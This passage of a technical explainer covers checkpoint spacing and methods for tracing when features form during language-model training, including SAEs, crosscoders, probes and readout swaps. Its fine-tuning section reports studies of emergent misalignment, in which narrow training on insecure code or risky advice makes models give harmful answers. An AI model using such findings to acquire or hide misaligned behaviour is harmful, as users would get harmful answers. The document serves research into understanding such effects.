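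The same study found few fading features in OLMo 2, whose earliest checkpoint in the analysis was from step 150. According to He and colleagues, the lack of earlier checkpoints could explain this, so OLMo 2 may not have developed differently.

When each test takes a lot of compute, bisection is an efficient way to find when a feature formed. Suppose a feature is absent at step 0 and present at step 143,000. The researcher tests the checkpoint in the middle of the list, keeps the half in which the feature must have appeared, and repeats. With Pythia's 154 checkpoints, eight tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the feature formed.

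Bisection assumes that a feature stays once it has formed. If the feature comes and goes, the search finds one of its appearances and misses the others. First testing a dozen checkpoints spread across the run would reduce this risk, but it could still miss a feature that lasts for less time than the gap between checkpoints.

### Even, logarithmic and event-triggered schedules

Developers saving 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps could space them evenly, about 935 steps apart. They could also space them logarithmically, saving every step at the start and then making each checkpoint about 7% later than the last. The table compares these schedules with Pythia's mixture of the two. The percentages are again the chance of finding a structure that lasts 300 steps.

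| Schedule | Gap near step 700 | Gap near step 1,500 | Gap near step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 935 steps (32%) | 935 steps (32%) | 935 steps (32%) |
| Logarithmic | about 50 steps (100%) | about 100 steps (100%) | about 7,000 steps (4%) |
| Pythia | 488 steps (61%) | 1,000 steps (30%) | 1,000 steps (30%) |

Logarithmic spacing suits a process that slows down. If the model changes at a rate of c/s at step s, where c is a constant, the total change between steps s and 2s is c ln 2 for any s, so checkpoints spaced at equal ratios have equal amounts of change between them. Training does slow down by some measures. Stecher and colleagues estimate that features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1% of training as afterwards.

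Some late changes are abrupt, however. Developers may switch to a different data mixture or lower the learning rate near the end of a run, where a logarithmic schedule has its widest gaps. They know in advance when these changes will happen, so they can add checkpoints around them. According to the *train.callbacks* documentation for OLMo-core, Ai2's training library, the library saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps by default and accepts a list of extra steps to save.

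Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes tended to develop the abilities they tested after training on about the same number of tokens. Developers could therefore train a small model first, saving it often, and then save the large model most often around the token counts at which the small one changed. This would not help with abilities that only the large model develops.

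Uneven spacing can mislead anyone who measures change between neighbouring checkpoints, because more training happens in a longer gap. This problem arose in a study by He and colleagues, who trained four small models. The training program saved an unplanned checkpoint near step 2,479, when an 11-hour computing slot ended, and the next came about 1,600 steps later. In three of the four runs, a measure of how far features had rotated peaked in that gap, which was the longest in the schedule. The researchers based their conclusions about timing on a different measure.

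Dividing the change between two checkpoints by the number of steps only partly corrects for differences in the gaps between checkpoints. Back-and-forth movement within a gap cancels out, so the result can underestimate how fast the network was changing during a long gap.

In an event-triggered schedule, the training code saves a checkpoint when a live measurement crosses a threshold. The trigger could be a jump in the loss or gradient size, a fall in the loss on chosen prompts, a rise in a probe's accuracy, or the distance the weights have moved since the last save. Developers could start with OLMo-core's monitor, which counts a spike whenever the loss or gradient size is more than six standard deviations above the average of the last 128 values. The monitor only records spikes, so developers would have to add the code that saves a checkpoint.

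This monitor is meant to detect instability and is poorly suited to finding new features. It responds only to increases, while a new ability is more likely to make the loss fall suddenly. It would also tend to miss slow changes, because the average and standard deviation adjust as new values come in.

A trigger usually fires after the change has begun, when the model's earlier state is gone. To preserve that state, the code can keep a rolling set of temporary checkpoints, such as the last ten at 50-step intervals, and make them permanent when the trigger fires. OLMo-core can make temporary checkpoints, but it deletes them each time it saves a new one, so developers would need to change this.

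Any trigger will miss changes that don't affect the signal it monitors. The arithmetic model that Kangaslahti and colleagues studied seems to have learned to carry digits without a visible change in its overall loss. A probe for carrying might have detected this, but only if someone had thought to look for carrying before training.

Triggers can also bias the conclusions. If developers save only when the loss drops, every feature will appear to form during a drop in the loss. Event-triggered checkpoints are therefore best used in addition to a regular schedule.

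### Abilities that disappear before the end of training

Even a perfect analysis of the final model cannot reveal an ability that the model lost during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that transformers can lose in-context learning, the ability to use information from the prompt. This differs from in-weights learning, which relies on associations stored in the weights during training.

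Suppose a model completes the prompt "oak 3, elm 7, oak" with "3". It could have looked back at the start of the prompt or, if the training data always paired "oak" with 3, answered from memory. Changing the prompt to "oak 5, elm 7, oak" shows which it did, because a model that uses the prompt will answer 5 and a model that relies on memory will still answer 3.

Singh and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on synthetic data for which either strategy could give correct predictions. In-context learning often appeared first and then disappeared as in-weights learning took over, across various model sizes and several datasets. The training loss kept falling throughout, so its overall trend would not have shown that the models had lost an ability. Someone who analysed only the final models would have found memorised associations and had no reason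 to suspect that the models had once used in-context learning.

Later work has tried to explain the effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites a paper that attributes both the emergence and the disappearance to "strategy coopetition", in which strategies both cooperate and compete. It also cites a paper on temporary structures in transformers that solve linear regression problems given in the prompt.

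With the synthetic data, memory could completely replace in-context learning. Ordinary text often depends on facts that appear only earlier in the same document, such as a character's name, so in-context learning is more useful to a language model. Singh and colleagues still see a possible problem for developers who train small models for a very long time to make them cheaper to run.

A few checkpoints can be enough to find a temporary ability. Saving at powers of two catches any ability that lasts until the step count has doubled, such as one present from step 10,000 to step 20,000. Developers who delete all but the last few checkpoints would lose the evidence, however long the ability had lasted.

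### Short fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, sometimes for only a few dozen steps. Many researchers use a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the smallest adapter is one column and one row of 5,000 numbers each, and the model adds their product to the original matrix. Saving this adapter means storing 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which makes it practical to save a checkpoint every few steps.

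Researchers have used such runs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this change involved a sharp transition, according to Rao, Gong and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the transition in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026).

Rao and colleagues saved adapters every five steps. Following Turner's method, they compared the adapter's weights v at each step t with the weights five steps earlier and five steps later, using the cosine of the angle between two differences:

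cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t).

The value is −1 when the weights move in a straight line, 0 when they turn at a right angle, and +1 when they reverse completely, so a sudden change of direction appears as a spike. This method can locate a turn to within about five steps, which suggests a similar resolution for the 2025 finding.

More frequent readings would not necessarily be clearer. Suppose each step moves the weights a distance of 1 in a constant direction and a distance of 3 in a new random direction. Over k steps, the steady movement adds up to k, but the random movement typically adds up to only 3√k because much of it cancels. The cosine is then about −k/(k + 9). A path with no real turns gives −0.85 when the readings are 50 steps apart, −0.36 at five steps and −0.1 at one step, so at the finest spacing it seems to turn sharply all the time. Rao and colleagues left out readings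 where the weights had barely moved, to reduce noise.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned. The cosine and the gradient size both spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but neither spike matched the change in the model's answers. The later phases had many peaks and troughs and no clear transition. A trigger based on either signal would have saved checkpoints at the wrong steps.

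This is reasonable evidence against relying on these signals, but the comparison with behaviour has weaknesses. Rao and colleagues say they tested the model's answers at every 25th checkpoint, which would be every 125 steps, but they also report a result from step 5. They also compare the spike in one run, which used a single small adapter, with misalignment scores from another, which used larger adapters throughout the model. The transition could have happened at different times in the two runs.

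The same experiments show that a change can be timed precisely and still be misinterpreted. Misalignment seemed to vanish within five steps of training on safe advice, after only 40 examples. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The five-step spacing was fine enough to time the change accurately, but the model seems to have been responding mostly to answer length.

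In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned open models on insecure code and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. Each run lasted 43 steps, with 128 examples per step. They report saving adapters every five steps, but the checkpoints in their results are all at multiples of four. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model trained on insecure code stayed about as well aligned as its counterpart until step 8, then became much less aligned. By step 8 it had made 93% of its eventual progress at writing insecure code.

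A four-step gap between checkpoints is 9% of a 43-step run, while Pythia's 1,000-step gaps are only 0.7% of its run. The sharp decline in DeepSeek-V3.1 could have taken one step or several, and saving all 43 steps would have shown which.

When misalignment appears to begin also depends on which behaviour the researchers measure and how sensitive their test is. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a checkpoint as safe if its alignment was not significantly worse than that of the copy trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small early decline. They also describe 2025 work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that a model's style and persona changed first and its alignment last. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. Dating misalignment from the overall change would therefore place it too early.

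Random variation between runs can matter more than the gaps between checkpoints. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. Saving every step would show more precisely when misalignment began in each run, but the two runs would still differ. Researchers would learn more about when misalignment usually begins in this model by training with more seeds than by saving more checkpoints.

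## Following one feature across saved checkpoints

To work out when a feature formed, a researcher has to recognise it in more than one checkpoint. This is fairly easy with probes, because the same label, such as "singular or plural", applies to every checkpoint. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives only a numbered list of unlabelled directions for each checkpoint. The list for step 1,000 doesn't show which direction in the list for step 2,000, if any, is the same feature.

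One cause of this correspondence problem is that the numbering of an SAE's features is arbitrary, since swapping two entries in the list along with their directions leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Chance also affects which features an SAE finds. Work by Paulo and Belrose, cited by He and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned partly different features. Two SAEs fitted to a single checkpoint would therefore differ somewhat, and a researcher comparing two checkpoints could mistake this kind of difference for a change in the network.

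The direction that represents a feature can also change during training. Suppose the plural signal lies along (0, 1) at step 1,000, (0.6, 0.8) at step 2,000 and (1, 0) at the end of training. The cosine of the angle between the first two directions is 0.8, but between the first and the last it is 0. If plural subjects activate the signal throughout, a researcher who identifies features by the words that activate them will find one lasting feature, while a researcher who identifies them by direction will find that one feature disappeared and another formed. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give different dates for when the feature formed, so a study needs to state which definition it uses.

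### Matching separately trained autoencoders

Stecher and colleagues identify a feature by the tokens that activate it. They proceed as follows:

1. Train a separate SAE for each checkpoint and layer. They used seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and four layers of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which makes 28 SAEs per model. For each token, an SAE keeps its 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero.
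2. Run every SAE on the same 20,000 token positions and record how strongly each feature fires at each one.
3. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, calculate the correlation r between every earlier feature u and every later feature v.
4. Pair the features one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing. Keep only pairs with r ≥ 0.5.
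5. Link the pairs into chains. A later feature without a partner counts as a birth, and an earlier feature without one counts as a death.

If a_u(s) is the activation of feature u at position s, b_v(s) is the activation of feature v, and bars mark averages, the correlation is

r(u, v) = Σ_s (a_u(s) − ā_u)(b_v(s) − b̄_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ ‖b_v − b̄_v‖).

It matters whether the threshold is applied before or after the pairing. Suppose the earlier SAE has features A and B and the later one has C and D, with correlations of 0.9 for A and C, 0.45 for A and D, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.1 for B and D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.05, so the algorithm chooses the second option. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects the pair A and D, and the analysis records that A died and D was born, even though A and C have a correlation of 0.9. Setting all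 correlations below 0.5 to zero before the pairing would prevent this error, because A would then be paired with C.

Chains can also link features that have little in common. Correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so two successive changes of 45 degrees, each with a correlation of about 0.71, can add up to 90 degrees. Both links pass the threshold, but the features at the two ends have a correlation of zero. Comparing each feature directly with the last one in its chain would reveal this.

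Stecher and colleagues count a feature as lasting, or a "persistent carrier" in their terms, if its chain covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 lasting features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Of the 49, 29 were present by step 1,000, a smaller share than in Pythia-160M.

The paper's definition of a lasting feature partly guarantees early births, because a feature born after step 40,000 cannot appear in the four checkpoints required. The paper reports that the share born by step 1,000 rises under stricter definitions and reaches 100% for features present at all six checkpoints. The 100% figure follows from the definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

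To test whether the lasting features matter, the researchers removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the model's loss rose. They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size. The first contained broad features (those whose firing covers that of many other features) that had not lasted. The second contained features that cover no others, matched on layer and firing rate. The table gives the increase in loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), with 95% intervals.

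| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad features that did not last | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features that cover no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-410M, removing the lasting features clearly did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the lasting features overlap widely with those for the broad features that did not last, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker. The paper reports a roughly 91-fold difference between the lasting features and the last group in Pythia-160M, but the ratio is uninformative because the smaller number is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of the comparison groups also reverses between the two models, and the paper does not explain why.

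According to an appendix, 19 of the 51 lasting features in Pythia-160M respond mostly to fragments such as broken Unicode characters, pieces of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001, even though they include the features a researcher would most want to follow through training, such as recognisable ones for word endings and sentence openings.

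The researchers also asked whether firing patterns at step 1,000 predict which features will last. In Pythia-160M, a simple classifier ranked a feature that would last above one that would not about four times in five. But lasting features are rare, and only 4 of the classifier's top 37 candidates lasted.

Features that fired in many different contexts at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive to the end than narrow ones (43% against 0.6% in Pythia-160M). Some of this difference may come from the matching. A feature counts as active if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sample, or 100 positions. With so few positions, small differences between two SAEs could push the correlation below 0.5 even if the network's feature had not changed.

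When an SAE fails, it can also look as if the model has lost many features at once. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. Stecher and colleagues found that the activations had collapsed into about 13 effective dimensions, which an SAE of this type cannot divide up well, and that training the SAE ten times as long barely changed the number of active features. The layer had changed, but the drop in active features doesn't show that the model had lost more than 500 separate features.

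The main text and the appendices disagree on several details:

- The cost of removing all 51 features is 0.90 nats in one place and 1.00 in another.
- The methods section describes setting the features to zero, and the results section describes replacing them with their average. For features that fire often, setting them to zero is the more drastic change.
- The dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, or 4 times as many. The first is more likely, because some of the features have numbers above 48,000, and a fourfold dictionary for this model would have only 3,072 entries.
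- The share of lasting features in Pythia-160M that were already weakly active at step 0 is 35%, 39% or about 40%.
- The six measurements that the classifier used appear in two different lists.

Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models, one training corpus and four layers per model, and that their evidence does not establish what causes lasting features to form. In the appendix, they report that repeats with other random seeds changed the number of lasting features by at most 12%, though the repeats may have found different features.

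### Starting each autoencoder from the last one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoid the matching step. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint, then trains a new SAE on each later checkpoint, starting from the previous SAE's weights. Entry 417 in each later SAE starts as a copy of entry 417 in the previous one, so it keeps its number. The later SAEs need less than a twentieth as much training as the first, and developers could train them while the language model is still training.

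The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues show that if the gradient never exceeds G and a change in the weights moves an activation x by at most L times as much, then

‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖ < ε whenever η < ε/(LG).

This is because a gradient step moves the weights by at most ηG and therefore the activation by at most LηG. The guarantee covers one training step, but most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the possible movement between them is 1,000 times as large. The researchers concede that real training may not meet their assumptions, and report separate experiments in which SAE-Track's autoencoders behaved much like conventionally trained ones.

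Their main results come from one layer of Pythia-410M, with further tests on Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 1.4 billion weights. They distinguish features that respond to a particular token, such as "century", from features that respond to a concept. One concept feature, for user authentication, fires on both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". Token features were present from the first checkpoint, while concept features emerged gradually. Of 256 randomly chosen features, some kept their meaning, some shifted to a new token or concept, and others began as noise and became coherent.

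To measure formation, they take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate a feature most strongly in the final checkpoint. They then run every earlier checkpoint on the same texts and calculate

M(t) = S_feature(t) − S_random,

where S_feature(t) is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on the 25 tokens, and S_random is the same average for unrelated tokens. If the chosen tokens have an average similarity of 0.7 and the unrelated ones 0.2, the score is 0.5. For most features the score changed smoothly, without a sudden jump. Concept features tended to start low, rise and level off, while token features had high scores from the start.

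In this form, the score uses only the final SAE to choose the tokens, so copying weights between SAEs cannot create the gradual rise. But the score starts from features that exist at the end of training, so it misses any that disappeared earlier. The high starting scores of token features also do not require any learning. Two occurrences of "century" enter the network as the same list of numbers, so their activations are likely to be similar even when the weights are random.

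Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions kept moving after the features had become recognisable, and stabilised only late in training. Stecher and colleagues similarly found that by step 1,000 their lasting features already fired much as they would in the finished model, but the features' directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Replacing the final SAEs' directions for these features with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features did.

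The agreement is useful because copying weights can make a feature's direction look more stable than it is, while training separate SAEs can make it look less stable, since each SAE may learn a slightly different direction. A researcher who matched features by direction alone would probably record many early deaths and births of features whose firing had hardly changed.

### Fitting one crosscoder to several checkpoints

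A crosscoder has a single numbered list of features for all the checkpoints it covers. For each token, it takes the activation x_c from every checkpoint c, combines them into one list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds each activation using that checkpoint's own directions:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)  and  x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E_c and D_c are the encoder and decoder matrices for checkpoint c, and b and b_c are constant offsets. In the version that Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, describe, training minimises

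Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_{c,i}‖,

where D_{c,i} is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second charges for every feature used.

The length of D_{c,i}, called the decoder norm, measures whether a feature exists at a checkpoint. If the length is zero, the feature contributes nothing there. For two checkpoints, researchers often use the relative decoder norm, ‖D_{2,i}‖ / (‖D_{1,i}‖ + ‖D_{2,i}‖). Lengths of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.9, which suggests that the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint, while lengths of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, which suggests that both checkpoints share it.

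Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. Most features began to form around a particular point, and more complex ones emerged later. The researchers also used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, to connect the development of features with performance on downstream tasks. In the conference version, they relate these results to earlier findings that transformers learn in two stages, which they call a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

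If most features seem to start at the same point in training, the network could really have changed then. The shared start could also depend on which checkpoints were chosen, as the fading features in He and colleagues' crosscoders did.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to only two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens of text, more than 1,500 times as much as the SAEs of Stecher and colleagues were trained on. To choose checkpoints, they looked for jumps in the models' accuracy on subject–verb agreement and for changes in the similarity of their activations.

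| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia trained on two million tokens per step, so its checkpoints correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Its accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between steps 64 and 2,000. None of the crosscoders could show when a feature changed between steps 2,000 and 143,000, or whether it disappeared and came back.

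The crosscoders reconstructed most of the activations well. Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2 nats, though the increase reached about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. Crosscoders trained on these widely spaced checkpoints also had more features that never fired.

A feature can exist without affecting the task of interest, so the researchers also estimated each feature's effect on agreement. They scored the model's preference for the wrong word,

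m = ln p(wrong word) − ln p(correct word),

and asked how much m would rise if they set the feature to zero. Suppose Pythia gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.3 after "The keys to the cabinet". Then m = ln 0.3 − ln 0.6 = −0.69. If both probabilities become 0.4 without the plural feature, m rises to 0, so the feature's effect is +0.69. The researchers approximated these effects from gradients, using a method called integrated gradients. They note that such estimates do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship, although earlier work found that they correlate strongly with the effects of real interventions.

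They then divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the total across the checkpoints. They call the resulting shares the Relative Indirect Effect. These are some of their results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
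| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a shift from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical categories. The shift continued after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens. They decided what each feature represented by reading the texts that activated it most strongly. They acknowledge that this method is partly subjective and that early features are harder to interpret.

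The "man" feature is harder to explain. The model may have stopped using it for agreement by step 2,000 and started again later, or the crosscoder may have used one entry for two different features. Relatively few of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but not in between, and these were generally less interpretable than the others.

The shares also don't show the size or sign of the effects. A feature with effects of 0.01 and 0.01 gets the same equal shares as one with effects of 1 and 1. A feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at the other also gets equal shares, because the formula ignores minus signs. Anyone using this measure should report the original effects as well.

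The researchers compared BLOOM's ten most influential features for agreement in different languages. Many early features, such as a detector for English main verbs, served one language, while later ones often served several. The overlap between languages was larger at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap had dipped slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

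### A crosscoder for weights

He and colleagues adapted the crosscoder to the readout. They used each token's row of readout weights at 32 checkpoints as input, instead of activations. Each row belongs to the same token at every checkpoint, so the inputs correspond automatically. The method needs only saved weights, not text, and covers the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. It reveals how the readout groups tokens, but cannot follow features in the hidden states.

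Their dictionary gives each token v a single strength z_{v,i} for feature i, shared by all checkpoints. It adds a gate, adapted from Ge and colleagues, that allows the feature to be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others. The feature is active for the token at checkpoint t only if

z_{v,i} ‖D_{t,i}‖ > θ_i,

where θ_i is a threshold learned during fitting. Suppose θ is 0.1, and the strengths are 0.5 for "are" and 0.2 for "were". When the decoder norm is 0.3, the products are 0.15 and 0.06, so the feature is active only for "are". When the norm has grown to 0.8, the products are 0.40 and 0.16, and the feature is active for both.

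This gate limits the histories that a feature can have. A feature can only gain tokens as the norm grows and only lose them as the norm shrinks, always in order of strength. If a real group of tokens lost "are" and gained "were" at the same time, the dictionary would have to split it into two features or describe it inaccurately.

The absolute size of the decoder norm is arbitrary, because doubling all of a feature's decoder vectors and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For this reason, He and colleagues divide each feature's norms by their maximum. This lets them compare when two features grew, but not how large they were.

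Their dictionaries for three Pythia models and OLMo 2 explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the readout rows, using about 1% to 2% of the features for each row. They also reconstructed eight held-out Pythia-160M checkpoints by interpolating between the dictionary's directions for neighbouring checkpoints, and these reconstructions were almost as accurate as those for the checkpoints used in fitting. This is good evidence that the dictionary captures more than the checkpoints it was fitted to, but the earliest held-out checkpoint was from step 10,000, well after the period when the readout changed most.

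He and colleagues also compared their method with two simpler ones on Pythia-160M. An SAE fitted only to the final readout reconstructed that readout well but failed on early checkpoints. Running a published SAE for a finished model on older checkpoints can therefore be misleading. If a feature seems to be missing, the cause may be that the SAE does not fit those checkpoints.

Fitting a separate SAE to each of the 32 checkpoints gave accurate reconstructions, but these SAEs used 11% to 14% of their features for each row. A shared dictionary of the same width fit similarly well using only 1.9% to 3.5%, depending on the checkpoint. Denser SAEs are harder to interpret and to match because each row is a mixture of more features. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a stronger penalty would have made the separate SAEs sparser but somewhat less accurate. The results might also differ for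 SAEs trained on activations.

### False births and false continuity

Each way of linking features can create events that never happened in the network. With SAE-Track, the main risk is false continuity. Suppose entry 417 responds to plural subjects at step 1,000, and the network later stops using the entry's direction. If the entry no longer fires, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so ordinary training leaves its weights unchanged. The direction then looks stable even though the feature has disappeared. Entry 417 could also drift to an unrelated feature, and researchers could not tell from its number alone. They should check how often an entry fires and which texts activate it at each checkpoint.

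The penalty in a crosscoder's loss can make an existing feature look newly formed. For one token and one feature, let a be the amount the feature should contribute at a checkpoint and u the amount it does contribute. In the version that Bayazit and colleagues use, the loss is (a − u)² + u, which is smallest at u = a − ½, or at zero if a is less than ½. A feature whose true contribution is 0.4 at step 1,000 and 2 at step 2,000 is therefore given contributions of 0 and 1.5. Judging by the decoder norm, the feature would seem to have formed between the two checkpoints, when it had only grown. The penalty in He and colleagues' dictionary levels off for large contributions, so it distorts strong features less, but it still penalizes weak ones.

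Crosscoders can also make features seem more continuous than they are. Training penalizes a crosscoder for every feature it uses, so if one early feature and one late feature respond to many of the same tokens, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by giving both the same entry. The strength of the penalty can greatly change how many features appear to persist. Experiments by He and colleagues fitted dictionaries of the same width to Pythia-160M's readout at the same checkpoints, with increasingly strong penalties. The share of features classified as persisting throughout training rose from about 1% to 83%, and the share that peaked early and faded fell from 43% to 7%.

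Repeating the fit with new random seeds would not have revealed this problem, because the shares varied by only about one percentage point between seeds. A claim that a certain percentage of features persist therefore needs to hold across a range of penalties. He and colleagues treat these percentages as qualitative.

| Method | Likely errors | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched by firing | False births and deaths when a match fails | Match two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint |
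| Each SAE started from the last | False continuity from copied weights | Run the series backwards from the final checkpoint |
| One crosscoder | Weak features missing, or different features merged | Refit with other penalties and checkpoints |

The check for separate SAEs gives a baseline for every later comparison. Suppose two SAEs for step 1,000 differ only in their random seeds, and 30% of their features have no match. If 35% of features have no match between steps 1,000 and 2,000, most of the apparent births and deaths could come from the SAEs. If 80% have no match, the network has probably changed a lot, or one of the SAEs fits its checkpoint badly. Comparing the reconstruction errors at the two steps would help tell which.

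## Checking when a feature or ability formed

Researchers usually date a feature or ability by plotting a score across checkpoints and finding where the score rises. That date can be wrong even when the checkpoints are close together and the feature is easy to recognise in each one, because the rise may come from a different part of the network, the way the score is calculated, or a peculiarity of one training run.

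### Separating the hidden state from the readout

Many studies date an ability by when the model starts to prefer the right answer. That preference also depends on the readout, which is still learning. A token's score is ℓ = h · w, where h is the final hidden state and w is the token's readout row. If these change by Δh and Δw between two checkpoints, the new score is (h + Δh) · (w + Δw). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old score gives

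Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The first term is the effect of changing only the hidden state. The second is the effect of changing only the readout, and the third arises only when both change. He and colleagues point out that the scores alone cannot separate these effects.

To compare two answers, replace w with the difference between their rows, d. For "The keys to the cabinet", d is the "are" row minus the "is" row, and the model prefers "are" when h · d is positive. In the invented example from the start of training, h is (1, 0.2) and d is (−0.5, 0), which gives −0.5. Suppose that at a later checkpoint h is (1, 0.8) and d is (−0.1, 1), which gives 0.7. The change of 1.2 consists of:

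- Δh · d = (0, 0.6) · (−0.5, 0) = 0
- h · Δd = (1, 0.2) · (0.4, 1) = 0.6
- Δh · Δd = (0, 0.6) · (0.4, 1) = 0.6

The new readout gives the old hidden state a score of +0.1, so that state already carried enough of the plural signal. Someone who looked only at the model's answers would conclude that it learned to recognise plural subjects later than it did.

A readout swap feeds the hidden states from one checkpoint into the readout from another. On Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, the model's own readout from that step scored the right verb above the wrong one for 80% of 320 subject-verb agreement prompts, and the final readout did so for 92.5%. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. Rotation changes the directions of the readout's rows but keeps the angles between them, so the gain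 depended on the directions of the final rows. The result of a swap therefore depends on the readout as well as the hidden states, and a failed swap doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

A probe avoids the readout altogether. The table gives accuracies for Pythia-6.9B, where 50% is chance.

| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
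|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in "The keys to the cabinet" and similar prompts | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Agreement with more varied nouns and verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| Choosing "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

For both kinds of agreement, the hidden states carried the subject's number while the model's answers were still at chance. The best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint did no better. The answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so we cannot tell from the files how long the delay lasted. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the answers improved together, with no clear delay.

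A probe can also date a feature too early, because it may find a direction that the network doesn't yet use. He and colleagues tested for this in Pythia-1B by removing eight directions, chosen for their importance to agreement, from the hidden states at step 1,000. The removal took away at most 1% of the hidden states' length, but the accuracy of the model's own readout fell from 78% to 50%, so the network was using those directions by that step.

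Swaps can also improve ordinary next-word prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss on Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats. But only 2.3% of this text was English, and the same swap raised the loss on English by 0.73 nats. The best readout for English, from step 512, lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats. Pythia was trained mostly on English, so the large average improvement is a poor guide to how much swaps help on the main language of its training data.

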